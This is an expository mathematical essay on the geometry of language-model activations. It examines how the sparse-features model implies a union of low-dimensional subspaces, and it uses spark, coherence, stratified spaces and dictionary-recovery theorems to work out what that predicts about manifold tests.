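# Sparse features in superposition as a union of low-dimensional subspaces, and what this predicts about the geometry of language-model activations

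## Features, sparse codes, manifolds and stratified spaces

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers who study the internals of these models often treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and ask how the points are arranged. One common view is that every point is a sum of a few fixed directions, each of which stands for some property of the text. Another, the manifold hypothesis, is that the points lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Many people hold both views, but they describe different shapes, and the difference matters for interpreting recent measurements of these spaces.

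### Activations and token embeddings

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It stores one vector, called a token embedding, for each vocabulary item. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 50,257 token embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and some layers mix in information from other positions in the text. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer, and d is the number of entries in that vector.

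The word "bank" has the same token embedding in "the river bank" and in "the bank raised its rates", but its activations differ because the layers have brought in information from the neighbouring words. The token embeddings therefore form a finite table with one point per vocabulary item, while the activations at a given layer form a cloud that gains points with every new text. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the token embeddings of four language models and rejected the manifold hypothesis for them. They warn readers not to confuse these embeddings with the vectors that later stages compute for whole sequences.

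A result about the table may also hold in later layers, but that has to be shown separately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that statements about directions in these spaces are well defined only if they specify the language model, layer, feature and dataset. It notes, for instance, that two theoretical analyses that derive directions for concepts cover only the last layer, so they don't support claims about the middle of the network. The choice of feature matters just as much. In a small network trained on records of Othello games, linear readouts distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when distinguishing the stones of the player to move from the opponent's.

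### The sparse-features model

The claim under study is an equation for activations:

$$x = Da + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is one activation, and $D$ is the dictionary, a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns in which each column is a feature direction. The sparse code $a$ lists one strength for each of the $m$ features, and at most $k$ of those strengths are non-zero. The features with non-zero strength make up the support, $S$. The noise must be small, because a large enough noise term would let any activation fit the model.

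There are more features than dimensions (m > d). In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) assume that the number of active features is much smaller than d, d is much smaller than m, and m is far smaller than the number of possible supports. They also require every strength to be non-negative, which changes the geometry slightly, as the example below shows. The equation is older than language models. In signal processing it is called dictionary learning, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) lists with principal component analysis among the classical models of low-dimensional data.

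Three separate assumptions sit inside the equation.

- **Features add up.** If a passage is in French and mentions a dog, its activation contains the "French" vector plus the "dog" vector, and neither vector changes because the other is there.
- **Each feature has one fixed direction.** A stronger feature moves the activation further along the same straight line, and the same column of $D$ serves for every input.
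- **Few features are active at once.** Most passages are not in French and do not mention a dog.

People often use the word "linear" for both of the first two without distinguishing them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates the idea that a feature is a one-dimensional direction from the idea that representations add and scale. The distinction is useful because evidence against one can leave the other unaffected. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that the days of the week are laid out in a circle. It disputed that all features are one-dimensional directions but kept the idea that activations are sparse sums of features.

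Most of the geometric constraint comes from sparsity. Without it, if the m feature directions span the space, every vector of d numbers is some combination of them, and the equation excludes nothing even with the other two assumptions in place. The limit k confines activations to low-dimensional flat pieces, one for each support. Because the dictionary is fixed, these pieces stay the same from one input to the next.

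Sparsity also determines whether we can recover the code from the activation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours in a plane, where red, green and blue are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel. If at most two of the three colours may be present, each point has only one code, but salmon can no longer be encoded because it needs all three.

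Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

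Feature directions that crowd together interfere with each other. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) works through the case of features arranged in a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a simple readout of either one gives 1.31 instead of 1. The crowding is much less severe in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending their result, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

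In real networks, the dictionary $D$ is unknown and has to be estimated from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert each activation into a sparse code and to rebuild the activation from that code, under a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The matrix that rebuilds the activations is the estimate of $D$. This estimate can be poor even when the autoencoder scores well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

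### Manifolds, singular points and strata

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point, even if it curves overall. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a globe is a two-dimensional one. The manifold hypothesis holds that data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension. Robinson and colleagues' version also requires the manifold to have low curvature, and they observe that many AI papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

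Two straight lines that cross, like the letter X, do not form a manifold. The X looks like a line near every point except the crossing. Removing the crossing point splits its neighbourhood into four pieces, whereas removing a point from a line leaves two pieces, and removing one from a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space leaves one. The crossing is therefore a singular point, meaning that the space near it does not look like flat space of any dimension.

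The union of a plane and a line that pierces it, like a sheet of paper with a pencil through it, has a singular point where the two meet. It also has no single dimension, even away from that point, because it is one-dimensional along the line and two-dimensional on the plane.

Both shapes are stratified spaces, which means they can be cut into manifold pieces, called strata, that fit together along their edges and may differ in dimension. The X has five strata, the four open arms and the crossing point. The pierced plane has four, which are the plane minus the point where the pencil crosses it, the two halves of the pencil, and the crossing point itself. Spaces can also be singular in other ways. Robinson and colleagues point to cusps, where the space comes to a sharp tip, and to pinch points like those between the links in a chain of sausages. Their test can detect an irregular place but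 cannot identify the kind of irregularity.

### Two features in the plane

The simplest case of the sparse-features model already produces the X. Let activations have two entries, and let there be two features, with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ that do not lie on the same line. Leave out the noise. Then

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2.$$

Suppose that only one feature is active at a time. Either $a_2$ is zero and $x$ lies on the line through $v_1$, or $a_1$ is zero and $x$ lies on the line through $v_2$. Across many inputs the data form two lines that cross at the origin, so they do not form a manifold. A sufficiently sensitive test should therefore reject the manifold hypothesis, but the rejection would not be evidence against linear features, because every activation is still a multiple of a fixed direction.

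If both features may be active together, with strengths that vary freely, the data spread over the whole plane, which is a manifold, and the crossing can no longer be distinguished. So the shape depends on which features occur together as well as on their directions. Engels and colleagues call a feature a mixture if its parts are never active at the same time (their example is the breed of a dog), and separable if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might for place names. How often this exclusivity occurs in language models is an empirical question, but *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that groups of mutually exclusive features may be very common, with each activation drawing its active features from different groups.

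If feature strengths cannot be negative, each line becomes a half-line starting at the origin. Two half-lines form a bent path, which is still a manifold by the loosest definition because it can be straightened, though it is not smooth. If the two directions are exactly opposite, like the paired arrows in the toy networks, the half-lines form a single straight line, which is smooth everywhere. With a third exclusive feature that has its own direction, the three half-lines form a Y, which is not a manifold even by the loosest definition because it cannot be bent into a line. A language model presumably has far more than two features, so the union is not a manifold whether or not strengths can be negative.

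### Containment and filling

The equation $x = Da + \text{noise}$ supports two readings, and the second is much stronger.

The containment claim is that every activation lies, up to noise, in the union of the flat pieces. The filling claim adds that activations spread over each piece they occupy, so near a typical activation they vary in as many independent directions as there are active features.

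Data can easily satisfy the containment claim without satisfying the filling claim. Suppose two features always appear together and one is always twice as strong as the other. Their piece is a plane, but the data lie on a single line within it, so an instrument that counts directions of variation would count one even though two features are active. The recovery theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the strengths 0 and 1, so their data are isolated points that don't fill the pieces. Elhage and colleagues drew the strength of each active feature uniformly from between 0 and 1, which fills a bounded patch of every piece, where the strengths are positive.

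It isn't obvious which of these a real language model resembles. Even a yes-or-no property, such as whether a passage mentions a particular person, could have a strength that varies smoothly, since *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the strength reflects how much evidence the input gives for the property. This is an interpretation, however, and it does not show that the strengths of several active features vary independently.

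The two claims also differ in how one could refute them. Containment is trivial to achieve if the dictionary can be arbitrarily large. Any thousand activations lie on a union of a thousand lines, one through each, so a dictionary with a thousand columns can fit them perfectly with one active feature per activation. Containment is a substantive claim only when a dictionary learned from one set of activations also describes new ones, with few active features and little noise. Lee and colleagues raise a related worry that hardly any observation could count against the weak form of the linear hypothesis, which says that some features are directions, whereas a single counterexample would refute the claim that all features are directions.

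The filling claim is easier to refute than the claim that activations lie inside the union, because it makes numerical predictions. It relates the local dimension of the data (how many independent directions they vary in near a point, at a stated scale) to the number of active features. A measurement that disagrees counts against the filling claim for that layer and dataset, but the activations may still lie inside the union. We therefore need to check the irregularities in published data against each claim separately, to see which follow from the sparse-features model and which would contradict it.

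## The shape of the set of k-sparse codes

If activations lie in a union of flat pieces, one for each support, the union is easiest to describe in the space of sparse codes, before the dictionary is applied. This space has one axis for each of the m features, so the features are at right angles and don't interfere with each other. The dictionary then compresses the space into d dimensions and can map points from different pieces to the same activation.

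### One flat piece per support

Choose a set S of features, let their strengths vary freely, and hold all other strengths at zero. These codes fill a coordinate subspace of dimension |S|, written $\mathbb{R}^S$. Every code with at most k active features lies in such a subspace for some S with k members, so the set of all k-sparse codes is

$$\Sigma_k = \bigcup_{|S|=k} \mathbb{R}^S.$$

*Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (Blumensath, 2018) describes k-sparse vectors as a union of $\binom{m}{k}$ subspaces, one k-dimensional subspace for each choice of k positions out of m. With 1,000 features and k = 3, there are 166,167,000 subspaces. With 10,000 features and k = 50, there are about $10^{135}$, so almost all of them contain no points from any given dataset.

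The pieces $\mathbb{R}^S$ and $\mathbb{R}^T$ share the codes whose active features all belong to both S and T. If S and T have no feature in common, the two pieces meet only at the origin. Sorting the codes by their exact support divides the union into disjoint parts. The codes with support exactly S are the points of $\mathbb{R}^S$ at which every strength in S is non-zero. They form a stratum of dimension |S|, because each of those strengths can change slightly in either direction without reaching zero. If strengths can be negative, the stratum consists of $2^{|S|}$ separate regions, one for each combination of signs. For two features and k = 1, the regions from all the strata are the four arms and the crossing point of the X.

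When some of the strengths in S shrink to zero, the code moves into the stratum of a smaller support. The boundary of each stratum therefore consists of whole strata of lower dimension. *First-order optimization on stratified sets* (Olikier, Gallivan and Absil, 2023) includes this property in its definition of a stratified set. Its three main examples are the set of sparse vectors with non-negative entries and two sets of matrices of limited rank.

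The union is not a subspace, because adding two k-sparse codes can give a code with 2k active features. For example, let k = 2, and suppose one code has active features for French and dogs, while another has active features for German and trains. Their average has four active features, so it lies outside the set.

### Unions of subspaces in sampling theory

This description comes from sampling theory, which studies how many measurements are needed to reconstruct a signal. Classical results assume that the signal lies in one known subspace. In compressed sensing, the signal has only a few non-zero coefficients, in unknown positions, so it lies in one of many possible subspaces. Yue Lu and Minh Do, and also Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies, studied general unions of subspaces and worked out when a set of measurements determines the signal uniquely and stably.

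Eldar and Mishali (2008) point out in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* that the early work did not include a practical method for recovering the signal. They narrowed the problem to signals that are sums of components from k subspaces, chosen from a list of m, and gave an efficient algorithm for that case. Ordinary sparsity is the special case in which every subspace on the list is a line. If the list includes planes or larger subspaces, features switch on and off in blocks.

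Blumensath extended the theory to infinite unions and infinite-dimensional spaces. His examples include signals that are sparse in an overcomplete dictionary, as activations are under the sparse-features model. His recovery algorithm repeatedly moves an estimate to the nearest point of the union. For k-sparse vectors, this step takes little computation despite the huge number of subspaces, because it only requires keeping the k largest entries in absolute value and setting the rest to zero.

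### Which features can occur together

The set $\Sigma_k$ allows every combination of up to $k$ features, but real features don't occur in every such combination. For example, if a model has one feature for "the whole passage is in French" and another for "the whole passage is in German", the two should not be active together.

Let K be the collection of supports that can occur. If removing a feature from any support in K gives another support in K, then K is a simplicial complex. It can be drawn with each feature as a point, each pair in K as an edge, and each triple in K as a filled triangle. Larger supports correspond to higher-dimensional versions of the triangle.

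The union of the coordinate subspaces for the supports in K is also the solution set of a system of equations, as *Toric Topology* (Buchstaber and Panov, 2012) proves. For each set of features missing from K, one equation sets the product of the strengths in that set to zero. A code satisfies all of these equations exactly when its support belongs to K. The French and German features contribute the equation $a_F a_G = 0$. For $\Sigma_k$, the equations set every product of k + 1 different strengths to zero.

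Suppose that six features form two groups of three, and that at most one feature in each group can be active. Of the 15 planes in $\Sigma_2$, only the nine that take one feature from each group remain. This is a small version of the arrangement that *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* describes as common in language models. The group rule can be stated entirely as a list of pairs that can't be active together. A limit of k active features can't be stated this way when k is at least 2, because it allows every pair and excludes only sets of k + 1 or more.

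Different simplicial complexes always give different unions. K can be recovered from the union because the code that gives every feature in a set S strength 1 and all others strength 0 lies in the union exactly when S belongs to K. Panov's *Stanley-Reisner Rings and Torus Actions* gives this correspondence for complex coordinates, and *Permutohedral complex and complements of diagonal subspace arrangements* (2025) gives it for real coordinates, the version that applies to feature strengths. Both state it for the complement, which is the space left after removing the subspaces, and label each subspace by the coordinates it sets to zero. *Moment-angle complexes, monomial ideals, and Massey products* instead labels each subspace by the coordinates that may be non-zero, so its labels match supports directly.

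The proof of a theorem by Bruns and Gubeladze, included in Buchstaber and Panov, also shows that if an invertible linear map carries one of these unions onto another, the two complexes are the same up to renaming the features. The geometry of the union therefore determines which features can occur together. When m is larger than d, the dictionary is not invertible on the whole code space, so this theorem does not automatically apply to activations.

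In real data, dropping a feature from a support that occurs can leave one that never occurs. If "dog" is never active without "animal", the support {dog, animal} occurs but {dog} alone does not. The stratum for {dog} then contains no data, but the containment claim still holds because the plane for {dog, animal} includes the "dog" axis even if no code lies on it. If "animal" can be arbitrarily weak, codes can come arbitrarily close to the "dog" axis without reaching it, and a measurement with limited resolution would not reveal that the axis is empty.

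Suppose that each feature is either off or has a strength of at least 0.5. Two codes with different supports are then at least 0.5 apart, so the data form separate patches that never meet, although the subspaces that contain them still intersect. The patches can differ in dimension, so the data may not be a manifold of one fixed dimension. But a test limited to distances below 0.5 would not detect any intersections.

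### The neighbourhood of a code

The crossings follow a simple rule. The argument below uses only the definition of a sparse code and does not come from a published source.

Take a code with support S and find its smallest active strength, ignoring signs. Switching off any feature in S would move the code by at least that amount, so every code closer than that still has all of S active. It can also have up to k − |S| further active features. The strengths in S can change freely, while the strengths outside S form a sparse code of their own. Near the chosen code, and measured from it, the union therefore looks like

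$$\mathbb{R}^{|S|} \times \Sigma_{k-|S|}(m-|S|),$$

where the second factor is the set of (k − |S|)-sparse codes on the other m − |S| features.

For a general complex K, the second factor contains only the combinations that can occur together with S. Panov calls this collection the link of S. If strengths cannot be negative, the first factor stays the same, but the strengths in the second factor can only increase from zero.

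If the code already has k active features, no others can switch on. The second factor is then a single point, and the neighbourhood is ordinary flat space of dimension k, so the code is a regular point of the union. Olikier and colleagues similarly show that, around a point in the top layer, their stratified sets are smooth as far as the next layer down. For a sparse code, the distance to that layer is the strength of its weakest active feature.

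If a code has k − 1 active features, one more can become active, and it can be any of the m − k + 1 inactive ones. The code therefore lies where m − k + 1 k-dimensional sheets meet. With 10,000 features and k = 50, a code with 49 active features lies on 9,951 sheets, and one with 48 lies on about 50 million.

When strengths can be negative and m is larger than k, these meeting points are always singular because at least two full sheets cross there, as the lines do in the X. When strengths cannot be negative, each sheet stops at the meeting place, so whether the point is singular depends on how many sheets meet. As with the half-lines in the plane, two sheets make a fold that one can flatten, while three or more make a singular point. The fold occurs only when m = k + 1. When m is at least k + 2, every code with k − 1 active features is singular. Every code with fewer active features is also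 singular, because it has singular points arbitrarily close to it and a regular point of a manifold cannot.

Olikier and colleagues identify the same codes by a different criterion. They study algorithms that minimize a function while staying inside the set. As such an algorithm approaches the edge of one sheet, the downhill slope available to it may shrink to zero, even though at the edge itself there is a steep descent onto another sheet. They call a point apocalyptic if this can happen there. For non-negative sparse vectors with k < m, the apocalyptic points are exactly the vectors with fewer than k non-zero entries. The criterion detects folds as well as singular points because it depends on the directions available at a point, not only on whether the set can be flattened there.

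### Three features and four features

Two small cases with k = 2 and non-negative strengths show the difference between a fold and a singular point. The calculations are again not from a published source.

With three features, the set consists of three quarter-planes, one for each pair of features. They fit together like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. Together they form the surface of an octant, one of the eight regions into which the coordinate planes divide three-dimensional space. The surface is not smooth, because two quarter-planes meet at right angles along each axis and all three meet in a corner at the origin.

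The set of nonnegative codes with at most two of three features active is still a topological manifold, because it can be mapped continuously onto a plane and back. The map subtracts the average of a code's three strengths from each of them, which sends (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The results fill the plane in which the three numbers add up to zero. The inverse subtracts the smallest of the three numbers from all of them, which returns (1, 0, −1) to (2, 1, 0). The map distorts distances, because the set's three right angles at the origin add up to 270 degrees, while a flat plane has 360 degrees around every point.

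With four features there are six quarter-planes, and three of them meet along each axis. The axis of the first feature is an edge of the quarter-planes for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Near any point on this axis other than the origin, the set looks like three pages attached to a spine. Removing the spine leaves three pieces, whereas cutting a small disc along a line leaves two. No continuous flattening can remove this difference, so the set is not a manifold.

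This is easier to see if we require the four strengths to add up to 1. Each axis then becomes a single point, giving four corners, and each quarter-plane becomes a line segment between two corners, giving six edges. The resulting slice is the set of edges of a tetrahedron, without its faces or interior. It is also a drawing of the simplicial complex for this case, with features as points and permitted pairs as edges. Three edges meet at every corner, just as three quarter-planes meet along every axis.

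A tree joining the four corners uses three edges, and each of the other three edges closes one more loop, so the slice has three independent loops. The boundaries of the four triangular faces are also loops, but any one of them is a combination of the other three. For the three-feature set, the slice is the outline of a triangle, which has one loop. These loops exist only at a fixed total strength or when the origin is missing, because in the full set, scaling every strength down to zero shrinks any loop to a point.

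The number of loops grows quickly with the number of features, m. For k = 2 there are m(m − 1)/2 edges and m corners, which gives (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent loops. With 1,000 features, that is 498,501 loops.

If strengths can be negative, each quarter-plane becomes a full plane. The slice now contains the codes whose absolute strengths sum to 1. It has two corners for each feature, one for each sign, and four edges for each pair of features. With three features, the slice consists of the edges of an octahedron. The three-feature set is no longer a manifold, because two planes cross along each axis.

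| Case, with k = 2 | Flat pieces | Half-planes that meet at a one-feature code | Corners and edges of the slice | Independent loops | Manifold in the loosest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, non-negative | 3 quarter-planes | 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 features, non-negative | 6 quarter-planes | 3 | 4 and 6 | 3 | No |
| 3 features, signed | 3 planes | 4 | 6 and 12 | 7 | No |
| 4 features, signed | 6 planes | 6 | 8 and 24 | 17 | No |

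Signs therefore decide whether the union is a manifold only in the borderline case m = k + 1.

### How often a code is a singular point

A set can have singular points where no data fall. Suppose every input has exactly k active features, and their strengths follow a continuous distribution. The probability that any particular strength is exactly zero is then zero, so with probability one every code has k non-zero strengths and is a regular point. This argument and the examples that follow are not from a published source.

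Codes can still come close to the crossings. The distance from a code to the nearest singular point is its smallest active strength. If k = 50 and the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that at least one is below 0.01 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Codes drawn this way have a typical length of about 4, so a measurement over neighbourhoods of even modest size will often include parts of several sheets.

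The probability that a code lies at a singular point of the union changes greatly if the number of active features varies from input to input. Suppose k is the largest number of active features and 30% of inputs have fewer than k. If m is at least k + 2 and every combination of up to k features can occur, then 30% of the codes lie exactly at singular points.

Nearly all codes in a dataset can be singular points. For example, if 10,000 features are each active independently with probability 0.005, the average number of active features is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. If k = 80 and the rare inputs above that limit are excluded, nearly every code has fewer than 80 active features and is therefore a singular point of $\Sigma_{80}$. This is detectable in the data only if some nearby codes have an extra feature at low strength. If every active feature has a strength of at least 0.5,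 the other sheets are empty near the code and the crossing is invisible at short distances.

If any number of features can be active at once, the set of possible codes has no crossings. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, all five features could be active together, so the possible codes fill a five-dimensional cube. When each feature is independently absent 80% of the time, about 33% of the codes are at the origin, 41% are on an axis, and 26% have two or more active features. In this setting, sparsity affects how the data are distributed over the cube but not which codes are possible.

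## What survives when sparse codes are compressed into activations

In the space of codes, two subspaces intersect in the codes that use only their shared features. Because m is larger than d, the dictionary D maps some non-zero vectors to zero, so it maps two codes that differ by such a vector to the same activation. D preserves the intersections between subspaces only if no two sparse codes differ by such a vector.

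### Spark and the intersection rule

The spark of D is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with nonzero coefficients adds up to the zero vector. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Donoho and Elad in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*. The three colour arrows at 120 degrees have spark 3, because any two are independent but equal amounts of all three cancel. A single repeated column is enough to reduce a dictionary's spark to 2.

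If the spark of $D$ is larger than 2k, different k-sparse codes produce different activations. Suppose that $Da = Da'$ for two k-sparse codes $a$ and $a'$. Then $D(a - a') = 0$, and $a - a'$ has at most 2k non-zero entries because each code has at most k. If $a - a'$ were not zero, some set of at most 2k columns of $D$ would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being larger than 2k. So $a = a'$.

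The rule for intersections follows at once. Let $V_S$ be the span of the columns in S, meaning all combinations of them. A point in both $V_S$ and $V_T$ has one code supported in S and another supported in T. These must be the same code, so its active features all belong to both supports, and

$$V_S \cap V_T = V_{S \cap T}.$$

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, state this rule as an easily deduced fact and build their main result on it. The rule implies that D maps the union of code subspaces onto the union of activation subspaces without adding or removing intersections. Each activation therefore lies in as many subspaces as its code does, and is a singular point whenever its code is.

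When strengths can be negative, the condition is also necessary. Any dependence among 2k or fewer columns can be split into two groups of at most k, and moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation. When strengths are non-negative, a weaker condition is enough, because two k-sparse codes can give the same activation only if there is a dependence with at most k positive and at most k negative coefficients. The only dependence among the three colours has three coefficients of the same sign, which is why two colours at a time gave unique codes even though the spark is only 3.

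Two columns that are negatives of each other are a worse case, because switching both on at equal strength gives the same activation as switching both off. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that trained sparse autoencoders often contain nearly opposite pairs, because the usual designs allow only positive strengths. Such a pair does little harm if its two features are never active together.

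### How large the spark is

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark can't exceed d + 1. It reaches that maximum when the columns are in general position, which here means that every set of d columns is independent. In that case we can work out the intersection of any two pieces whose supports have at most d members. The dimension of an intersection is the sum of the two dimensions minus the dimension of the joint span. The joint span has dimension |S ∪ T|, or d if that is smaller, so

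$$\dim(V_S \cap V_T) = \max(|S \cap T|,\ |S| + |T| - d).$$

The second term counts accidental crossings. In three dimensions, for example, the planes spanned by two disjoint pairs of features must cross in a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

The running example uses d = 768, as in GPT-2, with m = 16,384 features and k = 32. Figures calculated from these sizes do not come from a published source. Since |S| + |T| − d is at most 64 − 768 = −704, only shared features produce intersections. The spark is 769, so the codes would stay unique for any k up to 384.

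General position is a weak requirement. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every d-by-m matrix keeps k-sparse codes distinct once d is at least 2k. Their proof uses a polynomial in the matrix entries that is zero exactly when some set of 2k columns is dependent. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so a matrix with continuously distributed random entries avoids that set with probability one. Training doesn't draw a dictionary at random and might favour special arrangements, but almost any small change to the entries would remove an exact dependence. Near-dependence is the more realistic danger, and the spark does not detect it. The spark of a large dictionary is also hard to compute. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that deciding whether it exceeds 2k is NP-hard,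 so no known method is fast on all large cases.

Coherence is much easier to compute than the spark and gives a lower bound on it. Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns after both are scaled to length 1. If s unit columns are linearly dependent, the column whose coefficient is largest in absolute value can be written as a combination of the others, with no coefficient above 1 in absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with that column gives 1 on the left and at most (s − 1)μ on the right. So s is at least 1 + 1/μ, which is the bound that *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives for the spark.

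For random directions, the largest overlap is roughly $\sqrt{4 \ln m / d}$, which is about 0.22 in the running example. The bound then puts the spark at 5.5 or more, which means at least 6 because the spark is a whole number. This guarantees unique codes only up to k = 2. A better-designed dictionary would not help much. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary with given dimensions, is about 0.035 here, and a dictionary that reached it would have a guarantee only up to k = 14. Guarantees based on coherence are this weak because they allow for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and they all add up in the same direction. High coherence is therefore not evidence that the pieces of a union have merged.

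### Distances between the pieces

The spark says whether two codes give different activations but not how different they are. The restricted isometry property adds this. For a number δ between 0 and 1, it requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse vector z. The difference between two k-sparse codes can have 2k non-zero entries, so preserving distances between codes requires the inequality for all 2k-sparse vectors. With δ = 0.5, the distance between two activations is between 0.71 and 1.22 times the distance between their codes. Blumensath uses a similar condition for general unions of subspaces. In his version, a positive lower constant makes the map one-to-one, and its size limits how much an error in the measurement can grow when one recovers the signal.

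For a random dictionary in the running example, a typical set of 64 columns changes lengths by a factor between about 0.71 and 1.29. But the property must hold for every set of 64 columns, and there are about $10^{181}$ of them. The standard proof adds up the probability of failure over all the sets, and at these sizes it gives no positive lower limit on the factor. Two typical pieces are therefore well separated, but some pairs might be very close.

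Nelson and colleagues avoid the impossible count by requiring the inequality only for the supports that a sparse autoencoder produces, combined two at a time. They prove that this weaker condition makes the codes for those data nearly unique if features occur together in enough different combinations, and they report that learned dictionaries approximately satisfy it. This is encouraging for the subspaces that the data lie in, but the result concerns estimated dictionaries, which may differ from the directions that the language model uses.

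Distinct pieces can still be too close to tell apart. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "puppy" have an overlap of 0.95, so their lines meet only at the origin, at an angle of 18 degrees. An activation for "puppy" at strength 1 is 0.31 from the "dog" line, and noise of about that size would make it unclear which feature was active. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, measure the closeness of two subspaces by their smallest principal angle, which is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. That angle is zero whenever two pieces share a feature, so Garfinkle and Hillar remove the shared part before measuring the angle. In a random dictionary of the running example's size, the smallest principal angle between two typical pieces with no shared features is about 66 degrees.

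Weak features are a problem at any angle because an activation with one barely active feature lies close to the piece without that feature, as in code space.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that letting the next layer read each feature with a weighted sum is more demanding than keeping the codes distinct. If any decoding method is allowed, d needs to grow only like k log(m/k), but if every feature must have an accurate linear readout, d has to grow almost like k². Even then, the feature directions needn't be nearly perpendicular to one another. Each one only has to be nearly perpendicular to the readout vectors of the other features, and the paper gives examples where the feature directions are highly correlated. So the sparse-features model doesn't predict low coherence, even with the added claim that features are linearly readable.

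### Shared directions

Many datasets lie close to a collection of flat pieces, and enough pieces can approximate even a smooth curved surface. The sparse-features model is a stronger hypothesis because all of its pieces come from one dictionary.

Two k-dimensional subspaces chosen independently at random meet only at the origin if 2k is at most d. Elhamifar and Vidal call a collection of subspaces disjoint if every pair meets only at the origin, and independent if the dimensions of the subspaces add up to the dimension of their joint span. In 768 dimensions, at most 24 subspaces of dimension 32 can be independent. The union in the running example has vastly more subspaces than that, so it is not independent. It is not disjoint either, because two supports with five features in common have subspaces that meet in a five-dimensional subspace, even though 2k is well below d.

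How often this happens depends on the distribution of supports. If all supports of size 32 were equally likely, two supports would share 0.06 features on average, and about 94% of pairs of pieces would meet only at the origin, as arbitrary pieces do. Overlap is more common when some features are active often. If 100 of the 16,384 features were each active on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, 63% of pairs of inputs would share at least one of those 100.

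Because the pieces share directions, the union also takes fewer directions to describe. An arbitrary collection of 100,000 pieces, each of dimension 32, takes 3.2 million directions. If the pieces share one dictionary, 16,384 directions are enough, and each feature direction lies in about 195 pieces on average.

Elhamifar and Vidal's algorithm writes each data point as a combination of a few other points and groups points that appear in each other's combinations. They prove that it works for independent subspaces, and for disjoint ones under conditions on the angles between them and on how the data are spread. Subspaces that share features satisfy neither set of assumptions, so the algorithm's failure to find clean clusters in a language model's activations would not be evidence against a sparse dictionary.

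### Recovering the dictionary from the data

Shared directions also let us recover the dictionary from the union. If several supports have only feature i in common, their pieces intersect in the line of feature i. Hillar and Sommer use this idea to prove a uniqueness theorem. If D satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough varied k-sparse samples, then any dictionary with m columns that reproduces all the data exactly with k-sparse codes must equal D, up to the order and scaling of its columns. The theorem does not require this second dictionary to satisfy the spark condition.

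The proof starts by counting the supports a rival code can use, of which there are $\binom{m}{k}$. If the data contain $k\binom{m}{k}$ samples with the same true support S, at least k of them must share a support in the rival code. If any k samples from S are linearly independent, these k span the whole piece $V_S$, so the rival dictionary has the same piece. Hillar and Sommer then intersect pieces whose supports differ by one feature, which gives pieces of dimension k − 1, and continue down to single lines.

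The independence requirement is a form of the filling claim. If every feature in S always had strength 1, all the samples from S would be the same point, and the argument would fail at its first step.

The version of the theorem that fixes one set of codes for all suitable dictionaries uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples. If the dictionary is given first and the strengths are then drawn at random, $k+1$ samples from every support are enough, for a total of $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$. For the running example, these numbers are about $10^{200}$ and $10^{101}$, far more than any collection of text could supply. The theorem shows only that these numbers are sufficient, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which learning succeeded with less data.

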